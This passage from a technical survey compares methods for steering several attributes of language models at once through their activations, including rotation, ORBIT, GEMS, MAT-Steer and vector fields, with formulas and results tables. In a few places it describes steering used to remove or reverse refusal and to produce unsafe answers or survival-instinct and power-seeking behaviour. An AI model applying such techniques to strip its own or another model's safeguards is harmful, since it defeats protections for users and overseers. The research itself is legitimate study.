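| Setting, one after the other | 0.98 | 0.36 | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting in new coordinates | 0.83 | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the gain in range comes from setting rather than from the coordinates. The coordinates treat the two attributes equally, but their sensitivity of 0.83 is higher than 0.67, the average of 0.98 and 0.36. For myopia and wealth seeking, whose vectors barely overlap, setting gave myopia a smaller range than plain addition did.

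Part of the drop in sensitivity may also come from each unit of strength moving the activation less. By the formulas, raising a strength by 1 pushes the activation by the full distance between the two means. The same increase moves a set position by only half that distance, because −1 and +1 represent the two means. Fitting the intervals changes both distances, so the actual ratio is uncertain.

Setting one after the other had looked strong on the two-option questions, but when GPT-5-mini scored written replies from 0 to 10, its scores had a range of only about 0.1 to 0.2. The ranges were 2.2 and 3.3 for setting in the new coordinates, and 1.9 and 2.8 for plain addition. On two-option questions in Qwen3-8B, setting in the new coordinates did better than plain addition with the other control at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but worse at +1 (0.38 against 0.62). Ogasawara and colleagues measured neither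 coherence nor unrelated abilities, so the effect of setting on capability is unknown.

The fitted intervals may matter as much as the geometry. The team steered Llama 3.1 8B for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias. Plain addition with unfitted strengths lowered the truthfulness score from 63.0% to 43.5%, while addition with fitted intervals lowered it to 54.0%. Setting values instead of adding to them raised the score to 78.5% in the new coordinates and 84.0% without them.

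### The warmth and sycophancy experiment

The same team tested reducing sycophancy while increasing warmth, the combination a therapy assistant needs. Scores are percentages, and the goal is low sycophancy and high warmth.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Subtract the sycophancy vector | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Add the warmth vector | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
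| Both, "orthogonal AI" | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, set in new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The geometric methods recover 12 or 13 points of warmth, but the model remains much colder than it was without steering. If the scores are the percentage of two-option questions on which the model preferred the matching answer, it still chose the very cold reply over the very warm one 57% of the time.

Interference between the two vectors explains little of the loss in warmth. Subtracting the sycophancy vector alone lowered warmth by 35 points, and adding the warmth vector alone raised it by 4.5. If these effects were additive, applying both would give a score of 61.5 − 35 + 4.5 = 31, close to the 30 measured with plain addition. The loss therefore comes mainly from a side effect of subtracting the sycophancy vector, and the warmth vector is too weak to offset it.

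"AI" in the fifth row stands for alpha-iterative, Ogasawara and colleagues' name for plain addition. They do not define the orthogonal variant, but it cannot be an additive step in the new coordinates, because that would reproduce the row above it. An appendix mentions "removing the sycophancy trait from warmth", which would fit Gram–Schmidt. Whatever the variant does, it scores within a point of the full method, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer setting coordinates over pushing them.

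### Rotation

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the activation instead of adding a vector to it. Unlike a fixed strength, an angle has the same meaning at every layer, regardless of the activations' norm.

The method works in a plane with two perpendicular axes of length 1. The first axis, b₁, is a difference-of-means vector. Vu and Nguyen compute one at every layer and choose the one most similar to the rest. The second, b₂, comes from the main direction in which these vectors vary between layers. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane, the method turns it to an angle θ:

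h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂)

If p is (3, 4), its length is 5. A target of 0° gives (5, 0), which expresses the attribute as strongly as the plane allows. A target of 90° gives (0, 5), which removes it, and 180° gives (−5, 0), which reverses it. The activation's total length never changes. Vector addition is also a rotation if we hold the length fixed, but it rotates in the plane of h and the steering vector, and always by less than 180°. Deleting the attribute's direction corresponds to a target of 90°.

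An adaptive version rotates only the activations that point towards the attribute. Vu and Nguyen tested it mainly on refusal, in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They rotated in 10° steps around the circle and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. Accuracy stayed near the unsteered level in most models, but Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy between 160° and 280°. Rotating every activation left the models with at least 7 billion parameters coherent, but it often made both 3-billion-parameter models write incoherent text over a wide arc, including refusals in other languages. *Angular Steering* attributes this to other features that share the plane in smaller models. *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on the same rotation but applies it only at selected layers.

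A rotation changes only the part of the activation that lies in the plane, p. If p has length 0.5 in an activation of length 20, even a half-turn moves the activation by only 1.

### ORBIT

Rotating for several attributes in turn has the same problem as setting them in turn. Ghasemi and colleagues tried this for empathy and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, aiming to raise both. In each order, and in variants that summed or averaged the rotations, the sycophancy score stayed near its unsteered 1.9 out of 10. Their own method, ORBIT, makes one rotation for all attributes and raised sycophancy to 3.4 and empathy from 6.8 to 8.8. It works as follows:

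1. For each attribute, take the difference-of-means direction uₖ and a second axis at right angles to it, along which the differences between paired examples vary most.
2. Combine all these axes into one shared subspace. With K attributes it has at most 2K dimensions.
3. At each token, compute the gate gₖ = max(0, −uₖᵀh). An activation that already points towards the attribute gets a gate of 0, and one that points away gets a larger gate the further it points away.
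4. Form the target direction t by adding the uₖ, each multiplied by its gate, and scaling the sum to length 1. If every gate is 0, leave the token alone.
5. Split h into the part inside the subspace and the rest, turn the inside part to point along t without changing its length, and add the rest back.
6. Optionally, add a boost, which is a further push along each attribute's mean difference, multiplied by its gate and one shared strength.

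ORBIT does this before every attention and feed-forward layer, for the token being generated. The rotation keeps the activation's length, but the boost changes it.

Confining the rotation to the subspace protects everything outside it, but attributes inside can still interfere with each other because the target is still a weighted sum of the original vectors. With a similarity of −0.45 and gates of 1 and 3, the target has a component of 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35 along the first vector before rescaling, so the first attribute stays on the wrong side of zero. The rotation can also damage an attribute that needs no correction. For example, if two attributes are at right angles and their second axes are ignored, an activation at (−3, 4) opens only the first gate. The published pseudocode then moves it to (5, 0), which erases the second attribute. According to the accompanying description, the rotation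 may shrink to the plane of the one active attribute, which would preserve the 4.

The gate also works only if zero separates activations with the attribute from those without it. In the two-dimensional warmth example from the first section, the cold replies had activations of (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the vector was (2, 1). Both activations have a positive dot product with the vector, so the gate would not open for either reply. Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by placing the zero of each coordinate midway between the two means.

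### What ORBIT achieved

To detect cases where one attribute improves at another's expense, Ghasemi and colleagues define *geometric gain*. If Δₖ is the change in attribute k's score compared with unsteered replies, then

geometric gain = ±(|Δ₁| × |Δ₂| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

with a plus sign only if every attribute improved. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to each change to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) Gains of 4 and 1 give 2, which is below their ordinary average of 2.5. Changes of 4 and −1 give −2.

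The geometric gain is easy to interpret only when it is positive. Changes of 4 and −1 give a gain of −2, but so do changes of −2 and −2, which are clearly worse. When one attribute has fallen slightly, raising the other further makes the gain more negative.

The next table sets ORBIT beside the plain-addition results from earlier, averaged over the same three models and over both tones and personality traits:

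| Attributes | Method | Gain in attribute score | Coherence | Geometric gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain addition | 1.7 | 87.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | ORBIT | 2.3 | 88.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | Plain addition | 0.6 | 86.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | ORBIT | 1.5 | 88.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Plain addition | 0.3 | 86.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | ORBIT | 1.1 | 87.9 | 0.6 |

ORBIT keeps about half of its single-attribute gain when it steers three attributes at once, while plain addition keeps about a fifth. The two methods produce similarly coherent text, so a loss of text quality does not explain ORBIT's stronger attributes. ORBIT also scores higher on attributes than two trained methods, beating K-Steering in every comparison and MAT-Steer in a separate test on personality traits.

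Most of ORBIT's advantage over plain addition comes from the personality traits. With three traits, ORBIT gained 1.7 points and plain addition gained 0.3. With three tones, ORBIT gained 0.5 and plain addition 0.4, and plain addition scored slightly higher in two of the three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, both methods lowered the score of the worst-affected tone by about one point when three tones were combined.

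Some of the paper's figures conflict. With one attribute, geometric gain should equal ordinary gain, but the published averages are 3.2 and 2.3. For pairs of traits in Llama-3.2-3B, the average share of attributes that improved is 57% in the text and 81% in a table.

The boost seems to matter more than the rotation. On pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered replies scored 2.1, with a coherence of 92.9. Rotation alone raised the score to 2.4 and lowered coherence to 86.2. Adding the boost at its normal strength raised the score to 3.5 and lowered coherence to 82.2. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.1, but coherence fell to 56.6. ORBIT's strength therefore still needs tuning, because too much makes the text incoherent, as with any steering vector. Plain addition reduced coherence far more, to 45.8 at its normal strength and 6.0 at double.

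Tests with four and five tones in Llama-3.1-8B are hard to interpret. ORBIT scored 5.2 with four tones and 4.9 with five, compared with 4.6 for plain addition in both cases. Its coherence was 85.5 and 81.6, respectively. But the results include no unsteered scores for these combinations, and unsteered replies had already scored 5.2 with three tones, so ORBIT may not have improved on no steering. The five tones also include "concise" and "expert", which work against each other.

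In Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT raised the casual tone from 1.5 to 8.2 and lowered the expert tone from 7.3 to 1.4, while coherence fell by 10 points. This is weaker evidence of separate control than it seems, because a very casual reply usually sounds less expert anyway. Raising warmth without raising sycophancy would be a harder test, since the two tend to rise together.

ORBIT did little damage to unrelated abilities. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each was 72.5% without steering and 71.3% when steering three attributes. The largest fall was four points, on HellaSwag. The benchmarks are too small to detect small losses, but they would show a collapse like the one Gurgurov's team measured when they added two constant-strength vectors at every layer.

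### GEMS

Deng (2026) argues in *GEMS* that adding several vectors fails for two independent reasons. The first is that the added vectors lengthen the residual stream. Deng added vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism at 12 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B. By the end of those layers, the residual stream was 3.4 times as long as normal, and the probability of the most likely next token had fallen from 43% to 11%.

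The second proposed cause is interference between directions. When Deng added each vector alone, the final residual stream had a cosine similarity of about 0.65 with the added vector. When Deng added all three, the similarities fell to around 0.4. Overlap alone does not explain this fall, because the vectors had pairwise similarities of 0.74 to 0.87, so their sum points in nearly the same direction as each of them. For example, if three vectors of equal length have pairwise similarities of 0.8, their sum has a similarity of 0.93 with each. The fall may be a result of the collapse itself.

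GEMS adds four constraints. It steers only the output of the attention part and leaves the feed-forward part alone. At each token and layer, it applies Gram–Schmidt to make the vectors orthogonal to the current attention output and to one another. It then combines them in a sum that keeps the attention output's length:

a′ = ‖a‖(w₀e₀ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃), with w₀² + w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1

where e₀ is the direction of the original attention output a, and e₁ to e₃ are the corrected vectors. Finally, GEMS concentrates the steering around layer 14 and weakens it towards both ends of the 12 layers.

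The main test used 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with the same three vectors:

| Method | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 46 |
| GEMS | 49 |
| GEMS without orthogonalisation | 46 |
| GEMS with equal strength at every layer | 48 |
| GEMS applied to the whole layer's output | 2 |
| Plain addition | 2 |

GEMS avoided the collapse, but orthogonalisation was not the reason, since the model steered by GEMS without orthogonalisation still did as well as the unsteered one. The three extra correct answers under full GEMS are too few to show an improvement. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, followed the same pattern. On Wikipedia text it was 14.8 without steering, 15.2 with full GEMS, 15.5 with GEMS without orthogonalisation, and about 25,000 with plain addition.

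These tests measure what the steering preserved. There is less evidence that it produced the intended attributes. Excerpts show a chief executive's memo becoming more empathetic, then more accountable, then more blunt as Deng adds vectors. In a larger test, Deng identified the words that each vector made more likely on its own and checked whether their probability still rose with all three vectors active. It rose for 58% to 88% of prompts, compared with an average of 48% for random vectors. No judge scored the written replies for the three attributes, so it is unclear whether GEMS steers better than simply adding the vectors at lower strength.

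The default strengths of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 appear small. If these are the weights in the formula, the original direction keeps a weight of 0.99 and the attention output turns by less than 9 degrees. Orthogonalisation also changes what the later vectors represent. With pairwise similarities of 0.8, the third corrected direction has a similarity of only about 0.54 with the original third vector. A label such as "minimalism" then describes only the part of the vector that empathy and accountability do not share.

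### Small models, judges and entangled data

Nearly all the measurements come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *Angular Steering* gives a reason to expect larger models to tolerate rotation better, but its experiments stop at 14 billion. Deng tried GEMS on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters but provides only sample texts from them.

The comparisons are also limited by their reliance on judge models. Ghasemi and colleagues had a second judge from another company rescore the personality-trait replies from Qwen2.5-7B. The two judges' attribute scores correlated at 0.78, and both judges ranked ORBIT first, both with two attributes and with three, so one judge's quirks are unlikely to have produced the ranking. However, this agreement does not show that people would notice the difference, and both judges could make the same mistakes, such as scoring a flattering reply as empathetic.

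Entangled attributes are a deeper problem and are hard to avoid. Ogasawara and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of five replies, ranging from very cold to very warm, with instructions to keep the facts, advice and degree of agreement the same within each set. A model that checked the replies without seeing their warmth labels found 503 sets in which the correct answer contradicted the user, and it found no reply in those sets that endorsed the user's false belief. Even so, subtracting the sycophancy vector made the steered model colder. Balancing the warmth examples did not remove warmth from the sycophancy vector, which came from a separate dataset.

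When the team plotted the examples against the two vectors, the region for warm replies without sycophancy was nearly empty, even after the change of coordinates. Setting the activations there gives the later layers values they rarely encounter. The average sycophantic example also stayed close to the average cold one. This suggests that moving away from sycophancy would also move away from coldness and so increase warmth, although the team presents it as consistent with the loss of warmth.

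The examples also confound warmth with length. The very warm reply was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of the sets, and the average difference across all sets was 7.7 words. The warmth vector may therefore partly encode length, and making it orthogonal to the sycophancy vector would not remove that part.

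## Deciding when, where and how strongly each control acts

A steering vector with a fixed strength acts on every token, even when the attribute it controls is irrelevant to the answer. In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards wealth seeking with a vector trained by BiPO, then asked it how many episodes *Dragon Ball Z* has. The model gave a number and added that it would bring "a higher return on investment". Across 100 factual questions, 24% of the answers contained irrelevant remarks about wealth at strength 2 and 82% at strength 3.

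A gate that kept the vector away from such questions would prevent this. Gating would also make controls collide less often. If two gates each open independently on 20% of tokens, the controls act together on only 4% of tokens, whereas two fixed vectors act together on every token. But gates for related attributes don't open independently. A distressed patient who wants approval for a bad plan needs warmth and honest disagreement in the same sentence, so gating may be least effective at separating the controls that conflict most.

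Applying a control to fewer tokens preserves capability only if the other tokens didn't need it. Under the quadratic approximation, steering a fifth of the tokens at the same strength causes a fifth of the capability loss. If the engineer then needs five times the strength to get the same effect, each steered token causes 25 times the loss, and the total is five times that of steering every token at the original strength. Strengths that high may also make the text incoherent.

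### Setting the strength from the predicted change

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, reset the strength at every token without training anything. They computed a separate vector for each position in the reply, using 30 pairs of prompts, each containing four worked examples with or without the attribute. They then added these vectors to the attention head outputs of Mistral 7B Instruct.

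Tests of simpler schedules suggest why the strength should vary. With only the first token steered towards Italian, the model began its answer to a question about two types of desert with "Due", Italian for "two". With steering then off, it continued as if the word were English: "Due to the arid climate". A constant strength of 1 produced proper Italian, but a constant strength of 4 produced Italian words in no sensible order. Lowering the strength steadily to zero over the reply kept the attribute and disturbed the text less, so later tokens seem to need less steering than early ones.

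Their method, Dynamic Activation Composition, replaces the schedule with a measurement. For each attribute, at each token:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with that attribute's vector at strength 2, q.
2. From each of the two, take the most likely tokens that together hold about 40% of the probability, and pool them.
3. Rescale p and q so that each adds up to 1 over the pool.
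4. Set the strength to α = min(KL(p‖q), 2).

Suppose a reply is about to begin, and the pool contains "The" and the Italian "Il". Steering changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76, so the control acts at nearly full strength. A few words later, the steered and unsteered predictions may both give the same Italian word such a high probability that the pool contains nothing else. Its rescaled probability is then 100% with or without steering, so the divergence and the strength are both 0.

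Scalena and colleagues combined each of four languages (Italian, French, Spanish and Chinese) with either unsafe or informal answers. In most cases, their method best balanced expressing both attributes with keeping perplexity low, even though they ran each simpler schedule at its best strength. The measured strengths fell sharply after the first few tokens. Prompts with worked examples did worse because the model used the requested language but mostly ignored the unsafe or informal style.

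The fluency measure is the difference in perplexity from the output of the prompt with worked examples, so it also penalises a missing attribute. The grammatical English sentence about the arid climate scored 26.75, worse than the jumbled Italian at 5.09. The experiments cover only one model and at most two attributes at once.

The rule responds to any change in the predictions, even a harmful one. If strength 2 makes the text incoherent at some token, the divergence is large and the rule steers strongly at that token. The control can also wrongly stay off when steering alters the many less likely words but not the most likely one, because the pool may contain only the most likely word. Finally, the rule measures each attribute with the other controls switched off. It would therefore apply both of two overlapping vectors, such as those for a casual and an empathetic tone, and cause the overshoot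 described earlier.

### Feedback from the output

A controller can also measure the attribute itself and adjust the strength until the attribute reaches a target, much as a thermostat does. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this on OpenVLA, a model that takes camera images and instructions and outputs movements for a robot arm. If e is the target minus the current value, the strength is

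α = K_P·e + K_I·(sum of all errors so far) + K_D·(e − previous error)

The engineer chooses the K constants. The first part raises the strength the further the arm is from the target. The second raises it if the arm stays short of the target for long. The third depends on how fast the error changes, which helps keep the arm from swinging past the target. Babu and colleagues kept α between 0 and 20, because stronger interventions made the robot fail its tasks.

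Task success fell to as little as 1.8% with a strong fixed intervention, but stayed close to the unsteered level of 71.4% with feedback. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, reached 73.9% when steering for height and 76.1% when steering for speed. Its training rewarded task success as well as steering, so part of the gain over the unsteered level may come from learning the tasks better.

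Properties of text such as warmth are harder to measure during generation than a robot's height. The height is available at every step, but a judge model would have to read the reply after every token to score its warmth. An engineer could instead estimate warmth from the activations by measuring how far they lie along the warmth vector. Right after steering, that measurement mostly reflects the added vector, so the engineer would have to take it at a later layer or at the next token.

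### Conditions and floors

A simpler gate tests the input once and switches the control on or off for the whole reply. The engineer computes a difference-of-means direction between messages that need the control and messages that don't, then sets a threshold along it. In a therapy assistant, one gate could switch on the warmth vector when the patient sounds distressed, and another could switch on the anti-sycophancy vector when the patient states a belief.

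The effect of such a gate's mistakes depends on how often the control is needed. If 20 of 1,000 messages need it, a condition that detects 95% of those and fires on 5% of the rest will activate the control on 19 messages that need it and 49 that don't. Most of these activations are unnecessary, but a fixed vector would disturb all 980 messages that don't need the control. Misses compound in the same way as the failures of separate vectors. When a message needs three controls, three independent conditions that each detect 95% of cases will all fire only 86% of the time. A condition on the input also can't react to how the reply develops.

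*Activation capping* tests every token instead. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to stop models from drifting out of their usual assistant character. The method takes a direction v, scaled to length 1, that separates the default assistant from other characters the model can play, and sets a floor τ along it:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − vᵀh)·v

An activation above the floor stays unchanged, and one below it moves up exactly to the floor. This is a one-sided form of the setting operation from the previous section. Unlike full setting, it preserves the differences between activations already above the floor. ORBIT's gate is also one-sided, but its push does not stop at a chosen level.

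Lu and colleagues needed to cap several layers at once to see useful effects. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions along v, over 912,000 samples of the model acting as the assistant or as someone else. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), Lu and colleagues chose this percentile because it gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. The average position of ordinary assistant replies is close to this floor. Unless these replies hardly vary, a good share of them must fall below it, and the cap moves those too, if only slightly.

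*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports that cap floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's ordinary activations lie below the English floor, the cap raises them constantly, much as adding a fixed vector would. If they lie far above it, the cap barely acts, even when the model starts to drift.

Enforcing one floor can also push the activation below another. If two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.45 and a floor of 1 each, raising an activation from 0 to 1 along the first lowers it from 1 to 0.55 along the second. The second cap then has to act, although its floor was already met. A positive similarity is less of a problem, because raising the activation along one direction also brings it closer to the other floor. The second cap then adds less, whereas plain addition would add the same amount regardless.

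### MAT-Steer

MAT-Steer trains a vector and a gate for each attribute. It comes from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, a different team from the one behind COAST. With T attributes, the steered activation is

h′ = h + g₁(h)θ₁ + … + g_T(h)θ_T, with gₜ(h) = σ(wₜᵀh + bₜ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training finds the vectors θₜ and the gate parameters wₜ and bₜ, while the language model stays frozen. The method then rescales h′ to the length of h. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

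- *Alignment* is the distance between the steered activations of undesirable responses and the activations of desirable ones. It compares the two sets as whole distributions, so the data need not contain a good and a bad answer to the same question.
- *Preservation* adds up the squared gate values on desirable responses, which teaches the gates to leave them alone.
- *Sparsity* adds up the gate values on undesirable responses, so that only the gates that help stay open.
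- *Orthogonality* adds up the squared cosine similarities between the vectors.

For question answering, a search set the weights to 0.9 each for the preservation and sparsity terms and 0.1 for the orthogonality term. At run time, the method steers the tokens of the user's question at a single layer. The reply changes only because the model attends to these altered tokens as it generates text.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the gates on 100 toxic and 100 neutral texts. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on the toxic texts and 0.08 on the neutral ones. The gates for other attributes averaged 0.14 and 0.12. These values are low, but σ never reaches 0, so small pushes accumulate as attributes are added. If nine idle gates were each at 0.12 and their vectors were orthogonal and equally long, together they would push the activation √9 × 0.12 = 0.36 times as far as one fully open control.

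The main test measured truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and social bias (BBQ) with all three controls active. In Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on Toxigen and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ. The best rival steering method, LITO, reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1%, respectively. Two forms of fine-tuning also scored below MAT-Steer on all three benchmarks.

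The gates seem to contribute more than orthogonality. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell to 57.4% without the preservation term, 58.1% without the sparsity term and 59.7% without the orthogonality term. The test half of TruthfulQA has only about 400 questions, so the last drop is weak evidence that the orthogonality term helps.

Another experiment compared MAT-Steer with steering all tokens, random tokens or only the last token, to test whether it picks the right ones. MAT-Steer scored 61.9% on TruthfulQA, and steering all tokens scored 58.1%. The published table labels every row as Llama-3.1-8B, but its unsteered scores exactly match those reported for Qwen2.5-7B elsewhere in the paper. The rows may therefore come from different models, so the comparison can't establish whether MAT-Steer picks the right tokens.

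GPT-4o rated written replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and MAT-Steer won a comparison if its average score was higher. It won 55.8% of comparisons with LITO and 71.6% with a method that adds fixed vectors. The average favours longer replies because it includes verbosity. The fluency test measured whether answers resembled correct or incorrect reference answers, so it is a better measure of truthfulness than of fluency.

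### Baselines that another team could not reproduce

Ogasawara's team wanted to compare their coordinate method with MAT-Steer on the same three datasets. Ogasawara and colleagues could not fully reproduce the data split or adapt the code, so they quoted the published scores beside their own. The unsteered models turned out to differ far more than the steering methods did:

| Model and source | BBQ | Toxigen | TruthfulQA |
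|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered (Nguyen) | 51.8 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer (Nguyen) | 60.3 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Chat, unsteered (Nguyen) | 53.1 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Chat, MAT-Steer (Nguyen) | 61.3 | 57.8 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unsteered (Ogasawara) | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, set in new coordinates (Ogasawara) | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

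Ogasawara's team quoted scores for the base model but steered the instruction-tuned version. That difference explains little of the gap, because Nguyen's team also tested a chat version, presumably the one Ogasawara's team steered, and its unsteered Toxigen score was 50.0, still 39 points below Ogasawara's. The data split is also an unlikely cause, because the high baseline persisted across several splits. Ogasawara's team says it used the same scoring code, so the gap may come from differences in the prompts or in how each team built the answer options.

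On these numbers, a model steered by MAT-Steer does worse on Toxigen than a similar unsteered model in the other set-up, so absolute scores from the two papers can't rank the methods. Comparing gains is not much better, although both methods gain about 10 points on average. On Toxigen, MAT-Steer gained 9.5 points from a starting score near 50%, which removed 18% of the model's errors, while the coordinate method gained 6 points from a starting score of 89%, which removed 55%. A fair comparison requires running both methods on the same model with the same prompts, after checking that the unsteered scores agree.

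### Directions that change with the context

MAT-Steer varies how strongly each vector acts but keeps its direction fixed. Other methods recompute the direction from the current activation. K-Steering, from *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), does this by following the gradients of a single classifier for several attributes. It can steer towards wanted attributes or away from unwanted ones, and sharing one classifier avoids tuning each vector separately.

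If an attribute's score were a linear function of the activation, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and following it would just add a fixed vector. The method can adapt to context only because the classifier is non-linear. However, the classifier was trained only on activations from ordinary text. Following its gradient can produce an activation that scores highly but is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and this problem can't be detected from the score.

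Li and colleagues first tested whether context matters, without any training. They stored activations from replies that showed an attribute. For each new activation, they found the 64 most similar stored ones and steered towards their average. For corrigibility and coordination with other AI systems, this raised accuracy on two-option questions more than an equally large shift along a difference-of-means vector. Neither approach worked for narcissism.

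The full Steering Vector Fields method trains a small scoring network for each attribute. The score f is positive where an activation shows the attribute and negative where it doesn't, and the steering direction is the gradient of f. The network maps ten layers into one shared 64-dimensional space to keep the steering directions consistent across layers. Steering uses four layers.

To combine attributes, the method combines their scores before it computes any direction. The smallest of several scores is positive only if all of them are, so raising the smallest score moves the activation towards having every attribute. The minimum has no well-defined gradient where two scores are equal, so Li and colleagues use a smooth version, whose gradient is a weighted sum:

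direction = w₁∇f₁ + … + wₘ∇fₘ, with wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ/τ) / (exp(−f₁/τ) + … + exp(−fₘ/τ))

τ sets how closely the smooth version follows the minimum. With τ = 1 and scores of 2 for warmth and −1 for honest disagreement, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, so nearly all the steering goes toward honest disagreement, the attribute that is still missing. But the weights always add up to 1, so steering never switches off, even when every attribute is present. The scores also need comparable scales. If one network's scores are ten times as large as another's, the method can give too little weight to a missing attribute.

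The next table gives accuracy on two-option questions in Llama 2 7B Chat. The last column combines difference-of-means vectors.

| Combination | Attribute | Vector field, alone | Vector field, combined | Fixed vectors, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth and science | Wealth seeking | 86.8 | 77.2 | 53.2 |
| | Interest in science | 96.2 | 74.2 | 50.2 |
| Survival and myopia | Survival instinct | 82.6 | 71.8 | 57.2 |
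| | Myopia | 96.8 | 89.2 | 82.6 |
| All but wealth | Interest in science | 96.2 | 83.6 | 68.4 |
| | Survival instinct | 82.6 | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| | Myopia | 96.8 | 79.6 | 78.2 |

The vector field beats fixed vectors in every row, but every attribute still loses 8 to 22 points when combined. In combinations, the vector field also loses nearly all of its lead over RED, another trained method, which learns one scaling and one shift for the activations at every layer and uses them for all inputs. Averaged over seven single attributes, the vector field scored 87.2 and RED 74.2. In the three combinations, the vector field averaged 75.8, 80.6 and 78.4, and RED averaged 75.2, 78.2 and 78.0. Much of the vector field's advantage over fixed vectors may therefore come from training, and less from adapting to context.

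When Li and colleagues replaced the non-linear scorer with a linear one, average accuracy on three attributes fell from 88.5% to 51.0%. The unsteered model averaged 50.4%, so the linear scorer evidently failed to steer at all. Fixed difference-of-means vectors at several layers averaged 70.1% on the same attributes. We can therefore infer little from this ablation about how well a good fixed direction works, or whether adapting to context is essential.

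The results differed for written replies of up to 128 tokens. On a scale from 1 to 4, a judge scored wealth seeking at 2.26 when the method steered for it alone, 2.30 when it also steered for power seeking, 2.20 when it also steered for hallucination, and 2.36 when it steered for all three. Combining the controls therefore did not measurably weaken the effect on wealth seeking. That effect was modest even when the method steered for wealth seeking alone, since the unsteered model scored 1.58 and a score of 2 means a neutral reply.

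Steering for one attribute at a time had little effect on capability. MMLU accuracy was 46% without steering and 44% to 46% with it, and none of the 100 factual answers contained irrelevant remarks about wealth or power. Li and colleagues did not report MMLU accuracy for combinations of attributes.

### Adding an attribute, and the work at run time

Methods that measure or learn more about the context generally demand more work, either whenever the set of attributes changes or at every token:

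| Method | What a new attribute requires | Extra work during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Activation Composition | New vectors for each position | With k attributes, k + 1 more passes through the whole model per token |
| Feedback control | A way to measure the attribute at each step, and new constants | The measurement |
| Condition on the input | A vector, a condition and a threshold | One comparison per condition |
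| Activation capping | A direction and a floor | One projection per capped layer and token |
| MAT-Steer | Retraining all vectors and gates together | One small gate per attribute, on the question's tokens |
| K-Steering | Retraining the shared classifier | A gradient through the classifier |
| Steering Vector Fields | One more scoring network | A gradient through each small network at each steered layer |

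Dynamic Activation Composition requires no training but needs the most computation to run. With two attributes, each token takes four passes: one unsteered, one strongly steered for each attribute, and a final one at the chosen strengths. Li and colleagues object that tracking the divergence in this way undermines steering's main attraction, that it needs little computation.

Their own method never computes gradients through the language model itself, but it can still generate text more slowly than a fixed vector or RED. Updating the direction less often can save time, but updating it every four tokens instead of every token lowered the wealth-seeking score from 2.26 to 1.90, because the direction no longer suited the text written since the last update.

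Retraining MAT-Steer takes little compute. In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, each attribute adds 8,193 trainable parameters, split almost evenly between the vector and the gate. Checking the result is more work, because joint training can change controls that already worked. Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect by adding OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, to the three original datasets. MAT-Steer reached 77.5% on the new questions and lost an average of 0.3 points on the original datasets. Supervised fine-tuning reached 77.9% but lost 2.7 points.

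## Combining token probabilities or model weights instead

Controls that act on token probabilities or model weights, instead of activations, can also interfere with each other.

### Multiplying token probabilities

The basic rule takes the base model's probability p for each candidate token, multiplies it by one factor f per attribute, each raised to a strength λ, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

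p′(token) ∝ p(token) · f₁(token)^λ₁ · … · fₙ(token)^λₙ

Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. One control multiplies them by 2, 1 and 0.5, and another by 0.5, 1 and 2.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| First control | 71% | 21% | 7% |
| Second control | 26% | 32% | 42% |
| Both controls | 50% | 30% | 20% |

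Each control has a clear effect alone, but the two cancel when combined, as opposite steering vectors do, because multiplying token probabilities amounts to adding logits. Joint processing of the controls is less of a problem here because no layers follow the logits, although each chosen token still becomes context for the rest of the reply.

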